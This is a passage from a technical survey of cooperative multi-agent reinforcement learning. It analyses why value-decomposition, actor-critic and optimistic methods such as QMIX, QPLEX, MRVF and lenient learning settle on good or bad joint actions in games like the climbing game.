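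Policy gradient still fails in the climbing game, as value decomposition does. The climbing game has a worse equilibrium that attracts the agents, whereas in the XOR game they only have to pick one of two equally good joint policies. In the climbing game tests by Papoudakis and colleagues, VDN and QMIX averaged no better than MAPPO and IPPO. Fu and colleagues suspect that individual policies reached a poor local optimum in pass-and-shoot, one of their football drills, where these policies won 53.3 per cent of episodes, compared with 86.8 per cent for a method built on QPLEX. Individual policies did better than the value-based methods in the other five drills. *Why do policy gradient methods work so well in cooperative MARL?* (2022), a shorter account of the work by the same group, reports that policy gradient also matched or beat VDN in Hanabi.

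### The best-fitting sum in the climbing game

VDN's errors in the climbing game can be worked out exactly. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, derive a formula for the sum that best fits a set of data in the least-squares sense. It holds when a product policy collected the data and tried every joint action. In a one-step game, agent i's value is

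Qᵢ(aᵢ) = E[r(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] − ((n − 1)/n) E[r]

up to constants that cancel in the sum. The first term is the average reward for action aᵢ against the partners' actions in the data, and the second contains the average reward over all the data. For two agents, the fitted value of a cell is therefore its row average plus its column average minus the grand average.

With uniform data, the grand average in the climbing game is −3.44. The fitted values are as follows, with the true rewards in brackets:

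| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | −9.22 (11) | −10.56 (−30) | 0.78 (0) |
| Row 2 | −8.56 (−30) | −9.89 (7) | 1.44 (6) |
| Row 3 | −1.22 (0) | −2.56 (0) | 8.78 (5) |

The cell with the highest reward gets a value of −9.22, while the highest value, 8.78, goes to the cell with a reward of 5. Greedy agents therefore both play their third action and receive 5.

Agent 1's values rank the rows by their average reward against a uniformly random partner. The same averages drive the policy gradient from a uniform start, so the representation and the gradient lead to the same error here. In the climbing game, the fitted sum reproduces the coordination problem that Claus and Boutilier described. Sunehag and colleagues had expected VDN to ease that problem because it trains the agents centrally.

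Monotonic mixing fits the table better but selects the same cell. A monotonic function must use a single order for the rows and a single order for the columns, and its values can never decrease along either. Across all possible orders, the best fit to uniform data gives (3, 3) its true value of 5 and gives (1, 1) a value of 4.25. A QMIX network that fitted the data this well would value the best joint action, (1, 1), only 0.75 below (3, 3), but its greedy agents would still choose (3, 3) and receive 5.

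### How the fit changes as the team learns

Teams rarely train on uniform data for long. As the agents come to favour some actions, the averages in the formula shift towards the rewards those actions earn. Suppose both agents usually play their part of one cell, and each picks at random among its three actions in 5 per cent of rounds. The best-fitting sum then depends strongly on which cell they favour:

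| Cell | True reward | Data mostly from (3, 3) | Data mostly from (2, 2) | Data mostly from (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 11 | −5.39 | −63.31 | 10.95 |
| (2, 2) | 7 | 0.28 | 6.96 | −66.98 |
| (2, 3) | 6 | 5.59 | 6.57 | −37.92 |
| (3, 3) | 5 | 5.01 | 0.29 | −9.05 |

The fitted sum is accurate for the joint action the team plays most, but can be far off elsewhere. When the team mostly plays (2, 2), a sum can only add the losses from each agent switching to action 1 alone, so it assigns a value of about −63 to both agents switching, which would earn 11.

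The values also reproduce the path that Claus and Boutilier saw, from (3, 3) through (2, 3) to (2, 2). If the agents explore in 10 per cent of rounds instead of 5, they stop at (2, 3). Agent 1 still plays row 1 often enough to make column 2 look worse than column 3, and agent 2 switches to column 2 only when the exploration rate drops below about 8 per cent.

A team that already plays (1, 1) most of the time stays there. This agrees with Wang, Ren and colleagues' theorem that additive Q-learning on the team's own data has at least one stable solution that gives the optimal policy, provided the team explores little enough. But (2, 2) is also stable, and the theorem doesn't determine which solution a team will reach.

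Using uniform data throughout would not help. It leads to (3, 3) in the climbing game, and it can be worse in tasks with several steps, where errors in one state's values feed into the targets for another. The same paper constructs a task with two states and two agents in which the additive values grow without limit on uniform data if the discount factor is above 0.8. Training on that task was stable with exploration rates of 0.1 and 0.01. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) cites the MAVEN paper's finding that more ε-greedy exploration makes the limits of QMIX's monotonic mixing worse, and instead changes how much each joint action counts in the fit.

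The formula assumes that the data come from a product policy, but VDN and QMIX learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience collected under many earlier policies. A mixture of product policies generally isn't a product policy. Because the buffer includes old data, the fitted values also lag behind the agents' current behaviour.

The values learned by VDN and QMIX are also of little use for diagnosis. Unlike COMA's critic, they can't be used to find better joint actions for the deviation test, because IGM guarantees that the greedy team's current joint action has the highest learned value.

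### Decomposed critics with separate actors

IGM matters in VDN and QMIX because each agent acts by maximising its own value function. In an actor-critic method, a separate policy network chooses each agent's action, so the agents don't need to find the critic's best joint action. The critic can therefore combine the agents' individual values in any way that helps it learn, including ways that break monotonicity. Amato gives this as the reason the critic in FACMAC, described below, can be non-monotonic. Three well-known methods use this freedom to different degrees.

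*Value-Decomposition Multi-Agent Actor-Critics* (Su, Adams and Beling, 2020) presents VDAC, which decomposes the state value instead of the action value. One version sums the agents' local state values, and the other combines them with a monotonic mixing network like QMIX's. Every actor uses the same advantage, r + γV(s′) − V(s). In a one-step game like the climbing game, V is a single number that either version can represent exactly, and it serves only as a baseline. VDAC should therefore settle on the same joint policy as MAPPO there. Su and colleagues prove convergence only to a local optimum. In their tests on StarCraft battles, VDAC had better median performance than other actor-critic methods, but those battles don't test non-monotonic rewards.

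DOP decomposes the action value into a weighted sum:

Q_tot(τ, a) = Σ kᵢ(τ) Qᵢ(τ, aᵢ) + b(τ), with kᵢ ≥ 0

As before, τ stands for the agents' histories, and learned networks produce the weights kᵢ and the offset b. If COMA's advantage is computed from this critic, every term that belongs to a partner cancels. Agent i's gradient is then the average of

kᵢ(τ) Qᵢ(τ, aᵢ) ∇log πᵢ(aᵢ | τᵢ)

which leaves out the partners' actions and the noise they bring.

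The weighted sum also reduces the computation needed to learn from stored data. DOP's training target for old data needs the expected value of Q_tot over all the joint actions that the current policies might choose. With ten agents and 20 actions each, computing this takes 20¹⁰ terms, about ten trillion, with a joint critic, but only 200 with the weighted sum. DOP mixes this target with an ordinary one computed from fresh data, and Wang, Han and colleagues found that it learned faster with both than with either alone. On StarCraft maps, DOP did better than COMA, VDN and QMIX. A version trained only on fresh data, which differed from COMA only in its critic, remained stable on a map where COMA's policies deteriorated after two million steps.

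The sum's poor fit doesn't harm the policy gradient, which depends only on each action's average value over the partners' current policies. A sum fitted to data from the current policies preserves these averages up to a constant. In the climbing game, a critic that values the best cell at −9.22 therefore produces the same expected gradient as one that values it correctly at 11, and DOP also moves toward row 3 and column 3.

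Wang, Han and colleagues state that the ranking by averages holds for any mixing function that strictly increases with each agent's value. Their proof cancels a factor that is constant for a weighted sum but can vary with the partners' actions in a network like QMIX's. The monotonic fit to the climbing game is a counterexample because it ranks row 1 above row 2 although row 1 has the lower average. This doesn't affect DOP itself. DOP's main examples also don't test non-monotonic rewards. In the game with 14 actions per agent, for instance, an agent's right action never lowers the reward, whatever its partners do.

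### FACMAC's critic and its centralised gradient

*FACMAC* (Peng, Rashid and colleagues, 2020) makes the fullest use of the freedom that separate actors allow. It starts from MADDPG and replaces the critic with one that combines individual values. The standard version combines them with QMIX's monotonic mixing network. A second version, FACMAC-nonmonotonic, drops the restriction to non-negative weights.

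FACMAC also changes the gradient. If μᵢ(τᵢ) is the action that agent i's policy currently chooses, the gradient is

∇J = E[ Σ ∇μᵢ(τᵢ) ∂Q_tot/∂aᵢ ], with every slope measured at a = (μ₁(τ₁), …, μₙ(τₙ))

FACMAC uses the actions all the agents would choose now, while MADDPG takes the partners' actions from the replay buffer. Using current actions removes the part of relative overgeneralization that comes from partners' old, exploratory actions.

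By the chain rule, FACMAC's gradient is still made up of one slope per agent, each with the other agents' actions held fixed. Peng and colleagues therefore overstate the change when they describe FACMAC as optimising over the whole joint action space and MADDPG as optimising over each agent's actions separately. The two methods differ in the point at which they measure those slopes. With an additive critic, an agent's slope doesn't depend on its partners' actions, so the two gradients coincide, as Peng and colleagues note. If the team is at the top of a lower hill, such as the broad one where MADDPG settled in Chen and colleagues' game, every slope is zero, and so is FACMAC's gradient.

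Their own continuous test game has a narrow path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), along which the reward rises. Everywhere else, the agents pay a penalty that grows with distance from the origin, so an agent that sets out alone leaves the path. The results separate the effect of the gradient from that of the critic:

| Method | Partners' actions in the gradient | Critic | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | From the replay buffer | Unrestricted, takes in all actions | Stuck at a poor optimum |
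| MADDPG with FACMAC's gradient | Current | Unrestricted, takes in all actions | Finds the best joint action |
| FACMAC | Current | Monotonic mixing | Settles on a poor joint action |
| FACMAC-nonmonotonic | Current | Non-monotonic mixing | Finds the best joint action |

Measuring slopes at the current actions was not enough with a monotonic critic, because on the path one agent's best action rises with its partner's action, and monotonic mixing can't represent that dependence.

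The second non-monotonic task is a predator-prey game with three predators and one prey. When a predator touches the prey, the team gets a reward of 10 if another predator is close by and a penalty of 1 if not. MADDPG and standard FACMAC learned nothing useful, while FACMAC-nonmonotonic learned to catch the prey. But the penalty is only a tenth of the reward, so this result is weak evidence about tasks like the climbing game, where the penalty for a failed attempt is far larger than the gain from success.

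The unrestricted mixing network did about as well as the monotonic one on easy StarCraft maps, but significantly worse on harder maps. Peng and colleagues suggest that the extra freedom makes the critic harder to learn. Standard FACMAC, which uses monotonic mixing, beat DOP on all six maps tested. On a map with 24 agents, it won every test battle, while QMIX, which also uses monotonic mixing, struggled to find the best policy within two million steps. A monotonic critic is therefore a reasonable default, and a non-monotonic one is worth using mainly when the deviation test shows that an agent's best action depends on what its partners do.

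In tasks with discrete actions, FACMAC samples every agent's action from its current policy and uses a smooth approximation to pass gradients through the sampling. Each agent's update therefore again averages over partners who are still exploring, so nothing in the method should steer two agents with uniform policies in the climbing game away from their third actions.

### QMIX in teams of language models

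Monotonic mixing remains in use for new kinds of teams. *Agent Q-Mix* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses QMIX to decide how language models working on the same problem should communicate. In each round, every agent picks one of six communication actions, such as working alone, messaging all the others, querying one agent or debating with a partner. These choices determine who receives whose messages. The team reward is higher for accurate answers and decreases with the number of tokens (the units of text that the models process) the team uses. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, a team built on Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite scored 20.8 per cent. Microsoft Agent Framework and LangGraph, two standard tools for building such teams, both scored 19.2 per cent.

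Jiang and colleagues choose QMIX partly because IGM lets each agent pick its communication action separately. But IGM guarantees only that these choices maximise the learned team value, and communication could easily produce rewards that monotonic mixing can't represent. Suppose two agents hold the same useful fact. One message gives it to the rest of the team, and a second only uses up tokens, so the best plan is for exactly one of them to send it, as in the XOR game. Replacing QMIX with a non-monotonic critic and separate actors, while keeping the same six actions and reward, would test whether such cases reduce the team's accuracy.

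## Why more expressive decompositions can still settle on the wrong action

Monotonic mixing can't represent the rewards of the climbing game, so several methods allow a wider range of team value functions. Some can fit any table of rewards exactly. Their agents can still settle on the wrong joint action, because a method that can represent the right values may not learn them.

### Four ways around monotonic mixing

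In all four methods, each agent still plays the action with the highest value under its own function. The resulting joint action is the greedy joint action, written ū below.

*QTRAN* (2019) trains an unrestricted joint value function Q alongside the agents' own values. It then asks the sum of the agents' values, plus an offset V, to match Q only at the greedy joint action:

Σ Qᵢ(aᵢ) + V = Q(a) if a = ū, and Σ Qᵢ(aᵢ) + V ≥ Q(a) otherwise

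In the climbing game, the sum can equal 11 at (1, 1) and still be 10 at (1, 2), where the reward is −30. The low rewards around a good joint action therefore no longer lower its value. If the conditions hold, ū must be the best joint action under Q, because no other cell has a higher sum and no cell's Q exceeds its sum. QTRAN enforces the conditions through extra loss terms, so a trained network meets them only approximately. Amato adds that the proofs show only that QTRAN satisfies IGM, although some readers have taken them to show that it can represent every function that satisfies IGM.

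ResQ, from 2022, applies a similar idea to monotonic mixing. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give its team value as

Q_tot(a) = Q_mon(a) + w(a) Q_r(a), with Q_r ≤ 0

where Q_mon is a monotonic mix of the agents' values, and w is 0 at the greedy joint action and 1 everywhere else. The monotonic part can overestimate any other joint action, and the residual Q_r then brings the total down to the true reward.

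*QPLEX* (2020) starts from the sum of the agents' highest values and subtracts something for each agent that departs from its favourite action:

Q_tot(a) = Σ max Qᵢ − Σ wᵢ(a) (max Qᵢ − Qᵢ(aᵢ)), with wᵢ ≥ 0

The weights wᵢ in QPLEX can differ for every joint action. If agent 2 values column 2 at 1 less than column 1, a weight of 41 at (1, 2) lowers the team value from 11 to −30, while a different weight at (2, 2) makes it 7. QPLEX can fit any reward table this way and still satisfy IGM.

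Weighted QMIX keeps the monotonic mixing network but weights joint actions differently in the fit. An unrestricted joint value function supplies the targets. In one version, the best joint action has weight 1 and the others have a smaller weight α, so large errors on joint actions the team shouldn't play are penalized less. Finding the best joint action by search usually takes too much computation, so in practice the method gives weight 1 to the greedy joint action and to any that the unrestricted function rates higher.

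A common test game gives two agents three actions each and pays 8 if both play action 1, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. In the *QPLEX* paper's experiments, QPLEX and QTRAN learned almost exact values for all nine joint actions, while VDN's estimate for the best one was −6.2 and QMIX's was −8.

*Weighted QMIX* uses the same game as an example in which the best monotonic fit to uniform data picks the wrong action, but the example is mistaken. A table with 8 at (1, 1) and −6 everywhere else is monotonic, and its total squared error is 288. The table that the paper presents as the best fit has −12 wherever an agent plays action 1 and 0 elsewhere, for an error of 400. Replacing those −12s with −8, the value that QMIX learned, still leaves an error of 320. QMIX could therefore have represented the right choice with a smaller error, and training didn't find it. (The paper's general claim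 does hold in other games, including the climbing game.)

### Every joint action can become a local minimum

Ye and colleagues prove that similar failures also affect methods with a complete function class, meaning those that can represent every possible table of joint values. For any such method that satisfies IGM, gradient descent converges to a suboptimal policy on some tasks from some starting parameters.

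Suppose both agents' own values favour action 2 in the climbing game. IGM then requires the team value of (2, 2) to be at least as high as that of (1, 1). With uniform data, the best fit under that restriction gives both cells a value of 9, halfway between their true rewards of 7 and 11, and gives every other cell its true reward. The error could fall further only if (1, 1) had a higher value than (2, 2), which IGM permits only after the agents' own preferences have changed. If each agent prefers action 2 by a clear margin, no small change in the parameters can reverse those preferences, so gradient descent has reached a local minimum and the team keeps choosing (2, 2) and earning 7.

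The same construction works for any joint action. It gives the climbing game eight bad local minima, two of them at joint actions with a reward of −30, whereas under exact policy gradient (2, 2) is the only bad joint action where the team gets stuck. A complete function class removes representation error, but IGM then divides the possible value functions into regions, one for each greedy joint action, and gradient descent can get stuck in any of them.

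Ye and colleagues give a small example for QPLEX:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | −20 | 10 |
| Row 2 | 10 | 9 |

If QPLEX starts with (2, 2) as its greedy joint action, its values for the three good cells stay near 29/3, the mean of their rewards of 10, 10 and 9. The agents stay at (2, 2), although either could raise the reward to 10 by switching alone. Policy gradient would leave this cell from any nearby policy, since (2, 2) isn't an equilibrium. Testing deviations by one agent at a time would reveal the error.

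The theorem is weaker than its counterpart for policy gradient in one respect, because its bad starting set consists of the local minima themselves, not a region with positive volume. Local minima usually attract nearby starts, but the proof doesn't establish that these do, or how large their basins are. The proof also assumes a fixed data distribution that covers every joint action. Agents that explore around their current greedy actions keep changing that distribution, and therefore the loss.

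### Testing whether a greedy action returns

Tao and colleagues provide a way to analyse this changing loss. Several parts of a method depend on the greedy joint action without passing any gradient back to the agents' values. Examples are the exploration policy, the weights in Weighted QMIX and the switch w in ResQ. When the greedy joint action changes, these parts jump, and the gradient jumps with them. To find out whether training can settle on a joint action u:

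1. Set every part that depends on the greedy joint action as if it were u.
2. Hold those parts fixed and minimise the loss.
3. Find the greedy joint action of the result.

If the result is u again, u is a stable point. It is strongly stable if every minimum of the loss returns u, and weakly stable if only some do.

Tao and colleagues follow Weighted QMIX through one game with α = 0.1 and all joint actions tried equally often. They start with (1, 3) as the greedy joint action, which gives every cell a weight of 1. The best fit under those weights makes (3, 3) greedy, which changes the weights and therefore the next fit. This repeats until (1, 1) is greedy, and refitting then leaves it greedy. In a second game, they start from the best joint action, worth 4, and find that a fit favouring another joint action has a lower weighted loss. This is true for every α, so Weighted QMIX can't settle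 on the best joint action even if it starts there.

The climbing game is another such case. Let (1, 1) be the greedy joint action, with a weight of 1, and let the other eight joint actions have a weight of α. The best monotonic fit in which both agents still rank action 1 highest has a weighted squared error of about 1,460α. A monotonic fit in which both rank action 3 highest, with a value of 11 for (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 1) and (3, 3), has an error of only about 1,191α. Both errors are proportional to α, so changing α can't make the first fit better than the second.

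This contradicts a theorem in *Weighted QMIX*, which states that for any joint values, some α recovers the best joint action. In the better fit, (1, 1) shares the highest team value with three other cells. But the agents act on their own values, which rank action 3 above action 1, so they play (3, 3). The paper's other weighting, which gives full weight to joint actions whose value the network underestimates, also fails in the climbing game when α is small.

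The verdicts of Tao and colleagues on the three methods are:

| Method | Best joint action | Worse joint actions |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted QMIX | Not a stable point in some games | Can be stable |
| QPLEX | Stable | Several can be stable |
| ResQ | Always weakly stable, never strongly | Never stable |

A method is sure to end at the best joint action only if that action is strongly stable and no other is stable at all. None of the three methods meets this condition. Tao and colleagues also construct a game that QMIX solves easily but in which QPLEX has two bad stable points, so extra expressiveness can make an easy game harder.

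Their example for ResQ is a game with these rewards:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Row 2 | −12 | 3 | 0 |
| Row 3 | −12 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose ResQ has found (1, 1). Its monotonic part may then be 8 in every cell except (2, 3), where it is 9. The residual subtracts 9 there to give the correct reward of 0, and corrects the other cells in the same way. The total error is zero, but the agents' own values come from the monotonic part, so they now choose (2, 3) and receive a reward of 0.

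Weak stability is less serious than it may sound, because once a team has settled on (1, 1) with zero error, the gradient is also zero. The team can then drift away only through sampling noise or errors elsewhere in the network.

The analysis doesn't cover QTRAN, but the same procedure gives the same result as for ResQ if QTRAN's joint values are exact. QTRAN's error is zero when the sum of its individual values equals the reward at the greedy joint action u and is at least the reward everywhere else. If u isn't the best joint action, the sum must be higher at the best one than at u, so u can't stay greedy. If u is the best, other joint actions may still have higher sums, because these conditions set no upper limit on them. QTRAN's poor results in larger games must therefore have other causes, such as errors in the joint values or too little data on rare joint actions.

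### Clipping the reward already reached

Since a single fit rarely makes the best joint action the only stable point, Tao and colleagues fit several times and rule out more joint actions each time. Their method is called multi-round value factorization (MRVF). The first round fits a monotonic mixing network to an unrestricted joint value function Q, as usual. If the greedy joint action of round k − 1 was ūₖ₋₁, the target for round k is

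max( Q(a) − Q(ūₖ₋₁), 0 )

Every joint action that is no better than the previous choice now has a target of zero, while better ones have a positive target. If the first round in the climbing game ends at (2, 2), the second round's target is 4 at (1, 1) and 0 everywhere else. The penalties of −30 are gone, and monotonic mixing can represent the new table exactly.

The guarantee relies on a theorem about an ideal QMIX that always finds the best monotonic fit. If exploration is rare enough and draws whole joint actions at random, a joint action with the lowest target is never a stable point, so each round ends at a better joint action than the last until one reaches the best. After that, all targets are zero and the next round could end at any joint action, so MRVF stops when a round brings no improvement and plays the joint action from the previous round.

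Tao and colleagues tested MRVF on random one-step games in which the team gets a positive reward only if the agents jointly choose one of a few action combinations. With three agents and five actions each, 5 of the 125 joint actions give a positive reward. MRVF found the best of these every time. QTRAN and Weighted QMIX reached moderate rewards, while QMIX's reward was close to the smallest positive one. With five agents, the other methods rarely got a positive reward, but MRVF still usually found the best combination. When each of the five agents had eight actions, only 8 of the 32,768 joint actions gave a positive reward, and MRVF also did poorly, though better than the rest.

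In predator-prey with eight predators and a reward of 10 per capture, all methods did well when lone capture attempts carried no penalty. With penalties of 2 and 5, the predators stopped capturing prey under most methods, and returns fell to about zero. Weighted QMIX coped with a penalty of 2 but not 5, and ResQ's results fluctuated widely. MRVF had the highest return at every penalty level.

Exploring for longer, a much simpler change, also helped at the moderate penalty. QMIX normally reduced its exploration rate over 50,000 steps. When Tao and colleagues stretched that to a million steps, or kept the agents fully random during training, QMIX learned to capture at a penalty of 2, but not at a penalty of 5. Never capturing is a stable point in this game when exploration is rare, so reducing exploration too early can leave the team stuck there.

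MRVF's gains were smaller in SMAC, the StarCraft benchmark. It was best or nearly best on six maps, compared with three each for QMIX and ResQ, and one each for QPLEX, QTRAN and Weighted QMIX. Tao and colleagues point out that one unit's action rarely changes the return sharply in SMAC, so monotonic mixing already fits well. A single round of MRVF did almost as well as several.

Tao and colleagues attribute the remaining gain to extra information, because each agent receives the whole team's choice from the previous round. The stopping rule also needs the joint value function while the team is acting. If all agents see the full state, each can run the rounds for itself. Otherwise they have to communicate, which QMIX's agents don't do, so the comparison on partially observed tasks is uneven. Each extra round requires another evaluation of the agents' networks and the joint value function.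 They recommend starting with at most three rounds, and the third supplied only about 5 per cent of the final decisions in predator-prey and SMAC.

### Dropping the monotonic constraint

*Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) proposes the simpler step of removing QMIX's monotonicity constraint, so that the mixing network can combine the agents' values in any way. Nothing in the network then enforces IGM, so the team value can be correct for every joint action while the agents' own values lead them to choose the wrong one. Similarly, COMA's critic had the correct value for a joint action that its actors had stopped choosing.

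Hu and colleagues argue that exploration solves this problem. They accept that training with a fixed, uniformly random policy can end at a solution that violates IGM. But they claim that when agents mostly play their greedy actions, every such solution with zero error is an unstable saddle point, and training settles only on solutions consistent with IGM.

They tested this on two matrix games, with ε-greedy exploration. In game A, the team earns 12 if both agents play action 1, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. In game B, it earns 12 if both play action 1, 10 if either plays action 3, and 0 otherwise. The learned values lead the greedy agents to these rewards:

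| Method | Game A | Game B | All nine team values correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-monotonic QMIX | 12 | 12 | Yes |
| QTRAN | 12 | 12 | Yes |
| QPLEX | 12 | 12 | No |
| QMIX | 0 | 10 | No |

In game A, one agent in the non-monotonic version valued action 1 at 8.1 and the other actions at −4.3, and its partner's values were similar, so the agents' preferences were consistent with the team value. QPLEX's agents chose the best joint action in both games, and that choice determines the reward. Hu and colleagues still count QPLEX as a failure because its team values were wrong, by hundreds in some cells of game B.

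Unlike the climbing game, games A and B don't push a team away from the best joint action. In game A, each of the three actions earns −4 on average against a random partner, so agents that start by acting at random have no reason to avoid action 1. In game B, a team that earns 10 at (3, 3) can reach the 12 without losing reward, because one agent can switch to action 1 and the team still earns 10 until the other agent switches too.

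### The stability proof

The proof doesn't support the claim. Hu and colleagues replace ε-greedy exploration with a softmax over each agent's values, and study gradient descent on the loss

L(q) = Σ μ(a | q) ( r(a) − Q_tot(a; q) )²

where q lists all the agents' values and μ is the probability that they play joint action a. L is a weighted sum of squares with no negative weights, so it can never fall below zero. The solutions in question fit every reward exactly, which means that L is zero there. Each is therefore a global minimum, and a loss can't curve downwards from its global minimum in any direction.

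Writing out the curvature gives the same answer. Let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L. When all the errors are zero, the terms that come from changes in μ vanish, since each still contains an error as a factor. In any direction v, what remains is

vᵀHv = 2 Σ μ(a | q) ( v · ∇Q_tot(a; q) )²

which is never negative. For a solution that violates IGM, the theorem instead gives approximately −(2/τ)( r(a*) − r(ū) ), where a* is the best joint action and τ is the softmax temperature. That is a negative number, so it can't be right. Ordinary Q-learning, which doesn't differentiate through the exploration policy, also makes no update at these points because it has no error to correct.

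The preprint's appendix doesn't repair the argument. For solutions that satisfy IGM, it derives a squared expression much like the one above, but the derivation doesn't depend on IGM. For solutions that violate IGM, it asserts a negative curvature based on a Taylor expansion whose terms it doesn't show. A different proof wouldn't help, because the statement is false for this loss.

The appendix also assumes that one agent can raise the reward by switching to its part of the best joint action. At (2, 2) in the climbing game, that switch lowers the reward. Even if the appendix's formula were correct, it would give positive curvature there, so (2, 2) would be stable.

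The experiments still show that training without the constraint can line up the agents' values with the team value, at least in two small games. Something other than the claimed instability must explain this. Perhaps the values line up early in training, before the errors reach zero.

On larger tasks, Hu and colleagues also computed the target from the next joint action the agents took, because without IGM the agents' greedy actions no longer maximize the team value. They added a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states as well. The full method beat QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on three StarCraft maps and three football drills, over five runs each. On two other StarCraft maps, it learned more slowly than QMIX and ended at about the same level.

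Removing only the constraint worked very poorly on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, one of the harder maps. An unrestricted mixing network also did worse on hard maps in the FACMAC experiments. Adding the new target or the bonus to ordinary QMIX did not consistently help either, so the improvement seems to depend on combining the changes. The method is worth trying where monotonic mixing has failed, if someone checks afterwards whether the agents' greedy joint action has the highest team value.

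### Keeping the runners-up available

The best joint action under the learned values can also change during training, as the team discovers better ways to follow up an action. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jo, Lee and Han, 2026) illustrates this with a three-action game in which the team earns 8, 7 or 6 if both agents choose the first, second or third action. After training has converged, the rewards change to 6, 7 and 8. Weighted QMIX finds the first optimum but not the new one, and QMIX finds neither.

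Successive Sub-value Q-learning (S2Q) trains several sets of agent values, each with its own monotonic mixing network. The first set learns as in Weighted QMIX. The second uses the same targets, except that S2Q sharply lowers the target for the joint action the first set ranks highest, so the second should settle on the next-best joint action. For the third set, S2Q lowers the targets for the top choices of the first two sets in the same way. In the example, the third set already ranks the third action highest when that action's reward rises to 8, and the first set can quickly switch to it.

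During training, the team picks one of the sets at random, favoring those whose joint action has a higher estimated value, and all agents explore around that set's joint action. The agents have to communicate to pick the same set. After training, each agent uses only the first set, so the team no longer needs to communicate.

Jo and colleagues prove that the sets recover the best joint actions in order if the targets are lowered far enough. But the first set is trained exactly as in Weighted QMIX, with no targets lowered, so the theorem can't hold in games where Weighted QMIX misses the best joint action. In the climbing game, the first set could still rank the wrong joint action highest, however long it is trained.

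On six hard StarCraft maps, S2Q with three sets of values averaged a win rate of 73.4 per cent, compared with 43.9 per cent for QMIX. On the map 6h_vs_8z, the first set initially gave the highest value to moving away from the enemy, while the other two kept attacks available. The first set switched to attacking as the estimated value of attacking rose. Adding a fourth set made training less stable on that map.

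Jo and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Version | Average win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Full S2Q | 73.4 |
| Without the unrestricted joint value function | 70.6 |
| Always acts on the first set of values | 55.2 |
| Picks a set uniformly at random | 48.1 |
| Each agent picks its own set | 46.2 |
| QMIX | 43.9 |

Keeping the alternatives without trying them accounts for about 11 of the 29.5 points gained over QMIX. Most of the rest comes from the agents acting on them together. When each agent picked its own set, nearly all of the gain disappeared, even though the agents had learned the same kinds of alternatives.

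## Optimistic updates: giving good joint outcomes more weight than bad ones

Even with richer value functions, a team can settle on the wrong joint action, because each agent judges its actions by average outcomes that include the effects of its partners' mistakes. Optimistic methods change these averages by counting good outcomes in full and bad ones little or not at all, on the assumption that a partner caused the bad outcome and will learn to do better.

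### Four rules for independent learners

The oldest of these methods is distributed Q-learning, from Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*. Each agent keeps a table of values for its own actions, never sees what its partners do, and lets a value rise but not fall:

Q(s, a) ← max( Q(s, a), r + γ max Q(s′, a′) )

In the climbing game, once the agents have tried every joint action, agent 1's values for its three actions reach 11, 7 and 5, and agent 2's reach 11, 7 and 6. Both agents choose action 1, and the −30 payoffs have no effect. Lauer and Riedmiller proved that the method finds the global optimum in deterministic environments, as Zhao and colleagues note.

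In the penalty game, the maximum alone doesn't determine which action each agent should choose, because actions 1 and 3 both reach a value of 10. As Wei and Luke describe, distributed Q-learning therefore also has each agent change its chosen action only when another action has a higher value. Suppose the team first gets a reward of 10 at (1, 3). Row 1 and column 3 are then the only actions with a value of 10, so both agents switch to them. They stay there even after they discover that (3, 1) gives the same reward.

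Hysteretic Q-learning, from 2007, lets values fall, but slowly. If δ is the temporal-difference error, the update is

Q ← Q + αδ if δ ≥ 0, and Q ← Q + α′δ if δ < 0, with α′ < α

Setting α′ = α gives ordinary Q-learning, and with α′ = 0, values never fall. Wei and Luke's tests use a default α′ of a tenth of α. At that ratio, against a partner who picks at random in the climbing game, agent 1's values for actions 1, 2 and 3 settle around 6.67, 4.76 and 4.17, and agent 2's around 6.67, 3.33 and 5.42, so both agents prefer action 1. Agent 2 stops preferring it once α′ exceeds α/7, and agent 1 once α′ exceeds α/5.

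The frequency maximum Q-value heuristic (FMQ), from 2002, keeps ordinary averages and changes how an agent picks its next action. It adds a bonus to each action's average:

score(a) = Q(a) + c F(a) r_max(a)

Here r_max(a) is the highest reward the action has earned, F(a) is the fraction of tries on which it earned that reward, and c sets the size of the bonus. With c = 10 and a random partner, agent 1's scores for rows 1, 2 and 3 of the climbing game are 30.3, 17.7 and 18.3, so row 1 has the highest score by a wide margin. FMQ works only in repeated games with a single state.

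Lenient learning starts out forgiving and becomes less so with experience. Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013), in an extended version of a 2006 poster, tried the idea in both evolutionary search and reinforcement learning. Wei and Luke's later algorithm, LMRL2, gives each action a temperature T, which starts at 50 and shrinks by 0.5 per cent every time the agent plays that action. If a reward is at least as high as the action's current value, the agent always learns from it. If the reward is lower, the agent learns from it with probability

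1 − exp( −1 / (θT) )

where θ sets how long the forgiveness lasts. With θ = 1, a new action takes in about 2 per cent of its low rewards, and one that the agent has played 710 times takes in half of them. The temperature also controls exploration, so agents choose almost at random while they are forgiving and greedily later on.

If all values start at zero and every reward is negative, a forgiving agent ignores nearly every reward it receives. Wei and Luke therefore start each value at either the lowest possible reward or the first reward received. In games with many states, agents visit the early states most, so the temperatures of those states would fall before later rewards could affect their values. LMRL2 therefore mixes a tenth of the next state's average temperature into the current state's temperature.

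### When luck looks like coordination

An independent learner can't tell whether the reward for an action varies because of its partner or because of chance. Matignon and colleagues illustrate this problem with a variant of the climbing game that replaces the reward of 7 at (2, 2) with either 14 or 0, each half the time. The average is still 7, so (1, 1) is still the best joint action.

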